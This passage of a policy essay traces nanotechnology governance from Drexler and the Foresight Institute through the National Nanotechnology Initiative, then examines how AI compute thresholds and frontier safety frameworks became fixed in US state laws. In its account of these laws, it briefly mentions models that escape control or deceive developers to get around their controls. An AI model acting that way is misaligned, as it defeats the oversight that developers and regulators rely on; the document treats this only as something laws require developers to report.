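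Drexler warned in 1986 that tough machines able to copy themselves quickly might spread like bacteria and consume the living world, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". He also feared deliberate misuse, an arms race, and governments using the technology to oppress people. But he did not recommend a ban. According to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, he thought local prohibitions would only drive the work underground or abroad, because commercial and military rivals would carry on.

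If nobody could stop the technology, people needed to think about it early. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986. Their stated goal, according to MIT Technology Review, was to organise discussion of nanotechnology's technical and social implications. Software entrepreneurs such as Mitch Kapor of Lotus and John Walker of Autodesk supported the work. The institute held its first large conference in 1989, and Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1992.

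### Four stories about the first assembler

Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit worked out the politics in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which the Foresight Institute has put online. They supposed that somebody would build a primitive assembler in perhaps ten to twenty years, and told four stories about what might follow:

- Environmentalists, industry and health campaigners all welcome the technology. Laboratories and hobbyists develop it at full speed, until a military research group builds a replicator that eats everything.
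- Opponents portray it as a purely military technology, and democracies pass laws to suppress it. Open research stops. Governments that cannot trust their rivals start secret programmes, extremists start their own, and the disaster comes from somewhere beyond democratic control.
- Japan builds the first assembler and keeps the details secret. Europe and the United States follow, and commercial rivalry turns into an arms race in which strategists keep finding ways for the leader to strike first.
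- Researchers publish their results, the democracies cooperate and tighten controls on exports to dictatorships, and civilian uses dominate.

The authors called the story of uncritical enthusiasm absurd, partly because warnings were already in print, and hoped that the story of suppression would prove equally absurd. Their case against suppression depends on timing. In the suppression story, researchers have published the techniques before any law passes, so anyone with a modest laboratory can continue the work. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in 2024 proposed stopping much earlier, before there was a method to copy.

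The book also outlined a system of regulation, which in the Foresight Institute's online text separates experimental devices from approved products. Anyone could buy approved products, which would be made by "limited assemblers" that could not copy themselves or make anything else. Researchers could experiment almost freely, but only inside sealed microscopic laboratories that let out nothing except information. A wall one centimetre thick would be to a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across what a wall kilometres thick is to a person. Someone was expected to get around the rules eventually, so the aim was to buy time for others to develop defences.

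This was close to the containment that biologists had designed at Asilomar, but the biologists had bacteria to test, and the NIH could withhold grants from people who broke the rules. Foresight had no replicators to test and no similar way to enforce rules. From 2000 to 2006, it worked on guidelines for developers with a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Citing the NIH's rules as a precedent, the two organisations asked developers to design replicators that could not survive in the natural environment, although no laboratory had a replicator at the time.

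In all four stories, the public and officials start taking nanotechnology seriously only once an assembler exists, so the years before that were for preparation. The book's afterword, on the Foresight Institute's site, argued that a well-informed public would be better than a "startled public supporting half-baked schemes". It added that a few thousand people ready to write to Congress "in some crucial year" might make the difference between survival and disaster. The afterword did not anticipate that officials would become interested long before anyone had built an assembler, because they wanted to fund research.

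### How the White House built the National Nanotechnology Initiative

No crisis prompted the federal programme that made nanotechnology famous. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Lane and Kalil (2005) give an insider account of how it was created. Neal Lane was President Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil worked on technology policy in the White House.

The work began in 1996, when programme officers at the National Science Foundation and other federal agencies started meeting to compare the research they were funding at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. In autumn 1998 the White House turned these meetings into a formal interagency working group. A workshop in January 1999, led by the chemist Paul Alivisatos and Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard, helped produce a detailed research agenda.

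Lane and Kalil then sought more funding. They told the science agencies that White House advocates would support requests for more nanoscale funding than the budget office had advised. They briefed other senior staff and worked with researchers on easy-to-understand "grand challenges", such as storing the contents of the Library of Congress in something no bigger than a sugar cube, or detecting a tumour while it was still too small to see. They also helped the budget office's staff develop a rationale for spending more.

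They appealed to many interests, arguing that nanoscale research might matter as much as the steam engine or the transistor. They said it would help physics and engineering departments, which had fallen behind biomedicine in federal support, and that about two-thirds of the money would go to university researchers. They also argued that companies would not pay for work that might take twenty years, and that a 1998 evaluation had found no country yet led the field.

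In late 1999 Clinton chose the initiative as a priority for the next budget, and on 21 January 2000 he announced it at the California Institute of Technology. He asked Congress to raise annual funding from $270 million to $495 million. With support from industry, researchers and the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, Congress provided $422 million, an increase of 56%.

This largely fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurship, with a long period of softening up, a finished proposal, and a budget cycle that opened a policy window. But the proposal was for spending, so it could succeed without agreement on the technology's dangers. Social questions shared one of the initiative's five funding categories with workforce training.

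The initiative defined nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can behave in unusual ways. This definition covers carbon nanotubes, fine particles in sunscreen and the smallest parts of a computer chip, none of which can build anything. It would also cover Drexler's hypothetical assemblers, but only as a small part of the field.

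This broad meaning was in use before the Clinton administration. In November 1987 Foresight was already defending its own usage against a British trade journal that applied the word to any manufacture or measurement at roughly this scale. Funding then gave researchers a reason to adopt the broad meaning. The number of National Science Foundation grants with "nano" in the title rose from the low tens in the late 1980s to almost 600 in 2003. Path dependence makes the definition hard to reverse, because so many laboratories rely on it.

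The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* blames much of the resulting confusion on scientists and engineers, who used one name for two fields of research, one that might improve the world and another that might "utterly remake or even destroy it". According to McCray, the initiative's planners largely ignored Drexler's contribution as a thinker and populariser.

### Bill Joy's warning

In April 2000, between Clinton's speech and the vote in Congress, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired magazine. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because building a bomb takes the resources of a state, while private companies would make these technologies cheap and widely available. Joy took the possibility of runaway replicators from Drexler but drew the opposite conclusion, that people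 should give up some lines of research.

Joy's essay reached far more people than Foresight's newsletters but had no visible effect on the budget. Lane and Kalil recall "very little opposition" to the initiative. They write that most scientists rejected Joy's particular scenarios, though they credit the essay with showing why unintended consequences deserved attention. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny evolving robots attack people, spread the worry further.

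Drexler had wanted an informed discussion of a technology he thought would bring enormous benefits, but the government programme left the technology out and the public debate was about its worst case.

### The argument over fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule and was a leading scientific spokesman for the initiative. He had credited *Engines of Creation* with drawing him into nanotechnology, but in September 2001 he argued in Scientific American that assemblers could never work. *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2001) made the case for them in the same issue.

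Smalley made two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first was that an atom in a chemical reaction interacts with many of its neighbours as well as the one it bonds to, so a machine that controlled the reaction would have to hold all of them at once. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for all the fingers it needed. The second was that an atom bonded to a finger firmly enough to be carried might not come off.

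Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes bring whole molecules together in the right position and let ordinary chemistry form the bond. An assembler would do the same, using mechanical arms to carry reactive molecules.

Chemical & Engineering News published a longer exchange in December 2003, in which Smalley changed his argument. If assemblers worked like enzymes, he argued, they would need water, and chemistry in water cannot produce steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials Drexler's machines would require. If they worked without water, he said, Drexler had to explain what chemistry they would use. Drexler replied that his factories would use neither enzymes nor solvents. Small machines on a rigid frame would press reactive molecules together in the right place, much as machines in an ordinary factory position parts. Smalley did not believe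 that pushing two molecules together would make them react as intended, because the surrounding atoms also have to move in the right way.

The disagreement was therefore about whether position alone can control a reaction well enough, for enough kinds of material. In 1999 researchers at Cornell had used the tip of a microscope to attach a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom, so it was possible in at least one case. But a factory would have to perform millions of reactions a second with hardly any errors. Smalley had shown that the problem was much harder than popular accounts suggested, but not that it was impossible. None of the five people whom GiveWell's researcher interviewed in 2014 and 2015 suggested that the exchange had settled the matter. They generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle, though two of them were Drexler and a colleague.

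By 2003, Drexler had also stopped imagining swarms of free-moving assemblers and instead expected a desktop factory with its machinery bolted in place. Some of the criticism addressed his 1986 version, which most people still knew best.

### What the official reviews did with the question

Two days after that exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. It authorised several years of funding. Lane and Kalil thought its main practical effect by 2005 had been to add reviews and reports.

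One of those reviews was supposed to cover Drexler's subject. The House of Representatives had asked for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible, but the final Act replaced that term with "molecular self-assembly". Self-assembly usually means that molecules in a solution arrange themselves without a machine to guide them, which chemists already knew was possible. The Act did keep a separate request for a study of responsible development, which was to consider self-replicating machines.

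The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published its review in 2006 and gave the feasibility question four pages, which GiveWell quotes at length. The committee identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but found them hard to evaluate without experiments. It compared them to the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might become, and recommended funding researchers who could link experiments to the theoretical models.

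In June 2003, soon after newspapers wrote about Prince Charles's concern over grey goo, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a report. Drexler tried to calm the same fear by arguing, in a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported this argument in June as an admission, while noting that runaway replicators remained theoretically possible.

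The British report appeared the following month. By GiveWell's count, only two of its pages dealt with molecular manufacturing. The report placed fears of grey goo in "the realm of science fiction" and said that Drexler had retracted his position. That was an overstatement. He and Phoenix had argued that a runaway replicator would not arise by accident and that cheap weapons were the more urgent danger, but they still thought somebody could build such a replicator on purpose.

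The report gave far more space to the hazards of nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into cosmetics and coatings. Gram for gram, nanoparticles have much more surface to react with than larger particles, and they can reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. The two academies recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals even when the substance was familiar in bulk, that an independent scientific committee assess them before companies used them in consumer products, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

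These proposals suited existing agencies because toxicologists could expose animals to particles and measure the effects, and regulators could amend chemicals laws they already had. By 2005 the US National Toxicology Program was testing nanotubes, quantum dots and titanium dioxide, and the Environmental Protection Agency was considering whether its main chemicals law needed changes. But Lane and Kalil put the agency's spending on such safety research at less than 1% of the initiative's budget.

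### Budget politics or weak science

In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, Drexler (2004) blamed the politics of research funding. He argued that specialists from many fields had used the broad definition of nanotechnology to give unrelated work the glamour of the original vision, which he traced to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Once funding began, he wrote, the leaders of this "funding coalition" feared that public concern about dangers would threaten it, so they tried to exclude the original vision from the field it had named.

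Fear of a public backlash cannot explain why the planners first left Drexler out, because the White House settled its research agenda in 1999, before Joy's essay, and the broad definition was more than a decade old by then. It might explain why Smalley attacked Drexler's idea so publicly in 2001 and why Congress changed the wording of the Act in 2003. The Foresight Institute attributes Smalley's article to fear for government funding, but the institute was his opponent, so its account of his motives is weak evidence.

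The coalition's treatment of nanoparticles also counts against Drexler's explanation. Lane and Kalil, who were among the initiative's strongest advocates, called for more research into nanotechnology's health risks because a failure to manage them "could put the nanotechnology revolution on hold". People protecting a budget had reason to study a danger they believed in, but much less reason to discuss one that most of their colleagues thought impossible and that made the whole field sound frightening.

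Critics argue more simply that the vision lacked technical support. The two British academies pointed out that no funding agency had supported research on assemblers and that nobody had made practical progress in twenty years. The lack of funding partly explains the lack of progress, but ordinary competition for grants could produce both without a coalition. In one round, the National Science Foundation received 48 proposals for nanoscale research centres and could fund six. Lane and Kalil repeat a joke among scientists that "you have to do the experiment before you can write the grant", and Drexler had no experiment on which to base a proposal.

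Weak science does not explain everything, however. The National Research Council recommended some experimental work, but The New Atlantis reports that the government had funded neither Drexler's kind of nanotechnology nor those basic experiments. A field without powerful supporters can lose such funding for many reasons, but a lack of official endorsement does not explain this case.

Muehlhauser (2017) blames the advocates' own tactics in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a study for Open Philanthropy that compares molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. He found that advocates in both fields sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists resented the attention the advocates received and kept them out. In nanotechnology's case,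 the chemists whom Drexler annoyed were the best placed to do his experiments and review his grant applications.

The six years between Drexler's popular book and his technical one fit this account. Foresight concedes in its own history that the image of grey goo was a major obstacle, because scientists did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. But Muehlhauser calls his findings rough impressions and says doubts about feasibility may fully explain the slow growth. He also writes that President Bush created the initiative in 2003, but it had launched three years earlier.

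Drexler's proposal probably stayed out of the budget mainly because it was technically weak. Funding politics then helped make it disreputable, and his early publicity had left him few allies among chemists. In Haas's terms, Foresight had shared values, a theory of causes and a policy project, but officials never accepted its members as the experts. Berg's group already had that standing when it warned about recombinant DNA.

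### A debate without a crisis

No nanotechnology crisis came, so nobody can say whether officials would have turned to sealed laboratories and limited assemblers if one had. The case therefore does not test Friedman's claim about ideas lying around. The lack of a disaster also does not show that the warnings were wrong or that they worked, since nobody has built the machines they described.

The September 11 attacks were the closest Foresight came to a focusing event, but they did not involve nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology: Six Lessons from Sept. 11*, Drexler (2001) asked the institute's members that December for ideas and money to ensure that the field "never has its own Sept. 11". But the attacks had given officials many problems more urgent than a weapon that might exist decades later.

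The case shows that the people who first define a problem can lose control of it even if no one refutes them. Officials only had to broaden the definition of "nanotechnology." After that, someone who asked the government about the risks of nanotechnology would get a truthful answer about particles rather than the risks first debated. Surveys found that most of the public knew little about either meaning, so few people outside the field knew enough to object.

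It is less clear that Foresight started too early. GiveWell suggested that policy research might be better left until scientists agreed on whether the technology was feasible. Its interviewees thought that, barring a large secret project, anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss dangerous capabilities approaching. That is a good argument for waiting when progress is slow and visible, but keeping the discussion going cost little. Foresight's revenue in 2013 was about $814,000, while the federal initiative's budget for 2015 was over $1.5 billion.

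Some of the same people were meanwhile turning to AI. The first post on Foresight's blog, in May 2000, announced a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to build a general intelligence that could rewrite its own code. That year Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became MIRI. Drexler later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. The AI group turned its worry into problems that established researchers could work on, which the nanotechnology group had not managed to do. In 2015 Drexler told GiveWell that he knew of no technical research agenda for reducing the risks of molecular manufacturing. By then, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had each proposed one for AI.

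## How early proposals become fixed in rules

By 2015 the people worried about advanced AI had research agendas, but governments only began turning their ideas into legal duties in 2023. On 30 October that year, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. But by July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all put the same threshold into law.

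### Why early choices last

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gives path dependence a narrower meaning than "history matters". It occurs when each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive than the alternatives. Pierson, a political scientist, took four causes of this from the economist Brian Arthur, who had studied why one technology beats another. All four can apply to rules:

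- Set-up costs are high, so people keep using what they have already paid for. A developer that has hired staff and written procedures for one law would have to pay again for a different one.
- People learn by repetition. Lawyers, auditors and officials who have worked with a definition for years know where it causes trouble.
- Coordination makes a rule more useful as more places adopt it. A company that operates in every state would rather work with one set of definitions than several.
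- Expectations adapt. If legislators believe that one state's law will become the national model, they copy it, and the copying makes the belief come true.

Pierson thinks early choices are even harder to reverse in politics than in markets. Bad laws have no competitors to displace them, and voters struggle to tell which law caused which result. Politicians also bear the burden of a change now, while the benefits arrive after they leave office. Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to use political capital on the pension system because its shortfall was "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". Legislators who expect to lose power may also deliberately make their laws hard to repeal.

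The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that avoidable lock-in is rare, because investors will fund a better product even if it pays off only later. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one. His reply seems right for statutes, but it doesn't show that any particular statute is worse than the alternatives.

### The urn, and where it misleads

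Pierson illustrates the process with a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible mixture is equally likely. In each run, the share of red balls settles toward a fixed value, but nobody can predict that value at the start.

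Early draws have the most effect on the long-run result. A red ball on the first draw raises red's share from 50% to 67% and gives red a 75% chance of a long-run majority. If eight of the first ten draws are red, that chance is about 97%. A red ball drawn when the urn already holds fifty of each colour raises red's share only from 50% to 50.5%.

Policy differs from the urn model in several ways. Companies, campaigners and governors try to choose the next rule, whereas draws from the urn are random. Each draw adds one ball, but California's law has more influence than most because so many leading developers have their headquarters there. Governments also repeal laws, whereas balls never leave the urn. Pierson concedes that a government can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain's did with the metric system, though switching was fairly easy in that case.

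Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* stresses that institutions often survive while slowly changing. The British House of Lords grew out of informal talks between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century, and by the early nineteenth century its members inherited their seats. A rule can likewise keep its name or number while most of what surrounded it disappears.

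### How 10^26 got into the statute book

Biden's October 2023 executive order set a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies, at 10^26 operations. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, policy institutes and several AI companies had published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gave the same figure as an example of where a regulator might set the threshold. Officials may not have taken the figure from that paper, since it was also an obvious round number just above the computation used to train the largest models of the time.

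Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate the computation behind it:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.02 × 10^26.

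The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, fell between the two thresholds. It had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

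Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to define which models had to report and to keep that definition up to date. The 10^26 threshold applied only until the department issued its definition. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The states did not copy the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which used the main figure of 10^26 operations. The bill covered models that exceeded that figure and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because he thought that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that kept the 10^26 figure.

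Over the same period the number became harder to change. One federal department could have replaced it, but changing it now takes a vote in each of several state legislatures. In California, amendments to SB 1047 would have let a new state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a 2024 State Assembly analysis. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature, which would have to pass another law.

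### Whether computation measures danger

Critics think the number was a poor choice from the start and gets worse each year. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and training methods let smaller models match larger ones, and a trained model can perform better if it uses more computation on each answer.

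The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an example that December with its V3 model, which competed with leading Western models on standard tests. V3 used only 37 billion of its parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Standard tests don't measure danger, but their scores are relevant because the thresholds assume that more computation brings more capability.

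Over time, the threshold also catches too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models had passed 10^26 when Illinois acted, and that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then many of them may be ordinary products. The states partly account for this by reserving the heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. But revenue is no better a guide to danger than compute, and a well-funded start-up with few customers would be exempt from most of the law.

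The usual defence of compute thresholds is practical. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler point out that a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, and that outsiders can check the figure. Tests for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, can't be run until there is a model to test. A threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what safeguards a model needs.

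On those terms, the European rule is much easier to defend than the American ones. A provider can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate a model below that line if its capabilities or reach are comparable. The state laws don't allow this kind of case-by-case review, so they don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it proves. A federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models avoided the problem by naming no figure and leaving the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. That makes the scheme's coverage easy to update, but a developer can't tell from the order alone whether it applies.

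Computation is also getting harder to count. Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes the computation that a developer spends on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. The formula leaves that out, so its estimate can fall below the legal threshold for a model that exceeds it.

### From company policies to state law

The thresholds determine which developers have duties, and most of those duties began as company policy. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023, with safety levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards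 could handle. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits these policies with clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But he criticizes them because each company plans alone, and mostly for prevention. If a model escaped its developer's control, or helped to cause an attack that spread across several industries, the companies and agencies involved might be discussing their responses together for the first time.

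At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, though some missed the deadline. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, includes the same idea and gives companies a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, though they may choose another. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

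California made a framework compulsory that September, New York and Illinois followed, and each step altered what it took over:

| Step | Kept | Weakened or left out | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company policies, from 2023 | Starting point | Starting point | Capability thresholds, matching safeguards, promises to pause |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds of each company's choosing; the promise to hold back | Detail, since companies could sign first and write a policy later | A shared deadline; signatories from Asia, Europe and the Middle East |
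| EU code of practice, July 2025 | The company's own framework; no going ahead if the risk is unacceptable | Full publication, since a summary can be enough | Four risks every signatory must assess; outside evaluation in most cases; reports to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | The company's own framework, which it must publish | Any general duty to hold back a dangerous model; compulsory outside evaluation | Fines of up to $1 million; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
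| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | California's main definitions and framework | California's whistleblower protection; the Act's original ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Incident reports within 72 hours; statements of ownership; an office with power to write rules |
| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | The same template; New York's 72 hours and scale of fines | An early start, since the framework duty waits until 2028 | Yearly independent audits; anonymous reporting inside companies |

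The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. In Illinois's version, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of that internal use. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk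 of catastrophe.

The laws don't set a standard for the safeguards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine, which is an improvement on a voluntary promise. But it can also rewrite the framework, and in Illinois it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy already allows weaker safeguards if a competitor reaches a dangerous capability without them, and calls this a relaxation of commitments. Illinois's law would not forbid such a clause. The new audits would not prevent it either, because the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is any good.

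A reasonable argument for starting with disclosure requirements is that prescriptive rules for a new technology "risk freezing early assumptions into law", as Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to avoid this problem by requiring disclosure now and using the evidence to write better rules later. The legislature followed expert advice in taking this approach, and in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) it credited a working group that Newsom had convened with "sound principles for policy". The approach makes sense as long as someone writes the later rules.

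A less flattering explanation is that companies prefer laws based on documents they have already written. Carvão and colleagues recount the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation tends to serve the regulated, because a few firms with a great deal at stake organise better than a public whose members each have little at stake. This need not involve corruption. When legislators needed a workable text in a hurry, the companies had the most detailed ones.

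### Why the states copied one another

New York comes closest to a test of these explanations, because it first passed a different law. The legislature approved the original RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Its duties applied only to developers that had spent heavily on computing, whatever their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026. It closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

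Coordination explains the shared definitions well, since a developer saves work when two states use the same terms. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for a repeat. Coordination does not explain that cut, because smaller fines don't reduce developers' paperwork. Political bargaining is the likelier cause, with California's law as a convenient argument for the change.

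Illinois shows how easy copying becomes once a template exists. Digital Policy Alert dates the first state Senate vote on SB 315 to 21 May 2026 and Governor JB Pritzker's signature to 6 July, less than seven weeks later. Lawmakers had other drafts to choose from, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, which had the same title as California's law. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the signing as part of a state-led push for a national framework and quotes Pritzker's complaint that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation.

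When enough people expect a national framework, their expectation helps create one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) already calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. Illinois also tried to influence any future federal standard. All three states let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. A federal rule without audits would leave the Illinois duties in place unless Congress expressly overrode them.

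But Illinois's audits also suggest that early proposals do not completely fix later rules. The laws in California and New York did not require audits, though a version of California's SB 1047 had proposed them in 2024. Illinois took up the idea two years later. The common template made it easier to add this one new duty, since legislators did not have to argue about the rest.

### What can still be changed

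Because people know little about a technology's effects early on, Collingridge favored decisions that can be easily corrected. Legislators have three main ways to make rules correctable. They can let an agency update a rule, which is fast but leaves a political choice to officials. They can set a date for a review, which ensures that the rule gets attention but doesn't guarantee action. Or they can write a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a certain date unless the legislature renews it. This removes the advantage a law has as the status quo, but it also lets opponents end a good law by doing nothing.

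| Rule | Threshold | Means of revision | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Commerce Department could replace the figures | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Commission can amend the figure by a delegated act, unless Parliament or the member states object; general review by 2029 | In force; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models dates from August 2026 |
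| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Advice to the legislature from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Same as California | A state office can write rules | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Same as California | Yearly report from 2029, with any recommended changes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

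None of the three state laws has a sunset clause. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, one of the bills that lost to SB 315, had a similar provision that would have ended the state's duties as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping ones. Illinois's first official report is due in January 2029, a year after the framework duty begins. That is a long wait for a technology whose leading models change every few months, especially since the report may recommend nothing.

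The EU has the best mechanism in principle, because the Commission can change the number without reopening the whole Act. New York's arrangement may be nearly as flexible. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office inside the state's financial regulator will be able to write rules, a power neither California nor Illinois gave an agency on that scale.

A legislature can easily abandon an early law before anyone has to obey it, as Colorado's did. In May 2024 the state passed the first broad American law against discrimination by AI, covering systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) records that they replaced it in May 2026. Companies had spent some money preparing for the law, but no regulator had enforced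 it and no court had interpreted it. Pierson's mechanisms need time to take effect, which they do not get when a law is postponed.

The federal government's rules for its own use of AI have a more mixed record. Gaikwad and colleagues trace them from December 2020, when agencies were first required to list their AI systems. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify the people affected, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and opting out. Gaikwad and colleagues worry more broadly that governments find it easier to make AI visible to themselves than to give affected people something they can invoke. The frontier laws deal with private companies and a different kind of harm, but they similarly give officials a good deal of information and create no right for an injured person to sue.

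Even a rule that survives may have little effect. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. The first sign of whether anyone will use the state laws' provisions for revision should come in January 2027, when California's Department of Technology is due to start advising the legislature on whether the 10^26-operation threshold still covers the right models.

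## What public education does before people are worried

Specialists, companies and legislators wrote the rules on frontier AI, and few voters took part. Many people who work on a new technology want the public to learn about it before anything goes wrong, because they expect informed people to judge it better and more calmly when something does. The Foresight Institute hoped for this in the 1990s, and governments and universities have since funded such education.

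The expectation combines four claims:

- People learn something from the material.
- What they learn changes their views.
- The change lasts for months or years.
- It survives a crisis, when alarming news competes with what people learned earlier.

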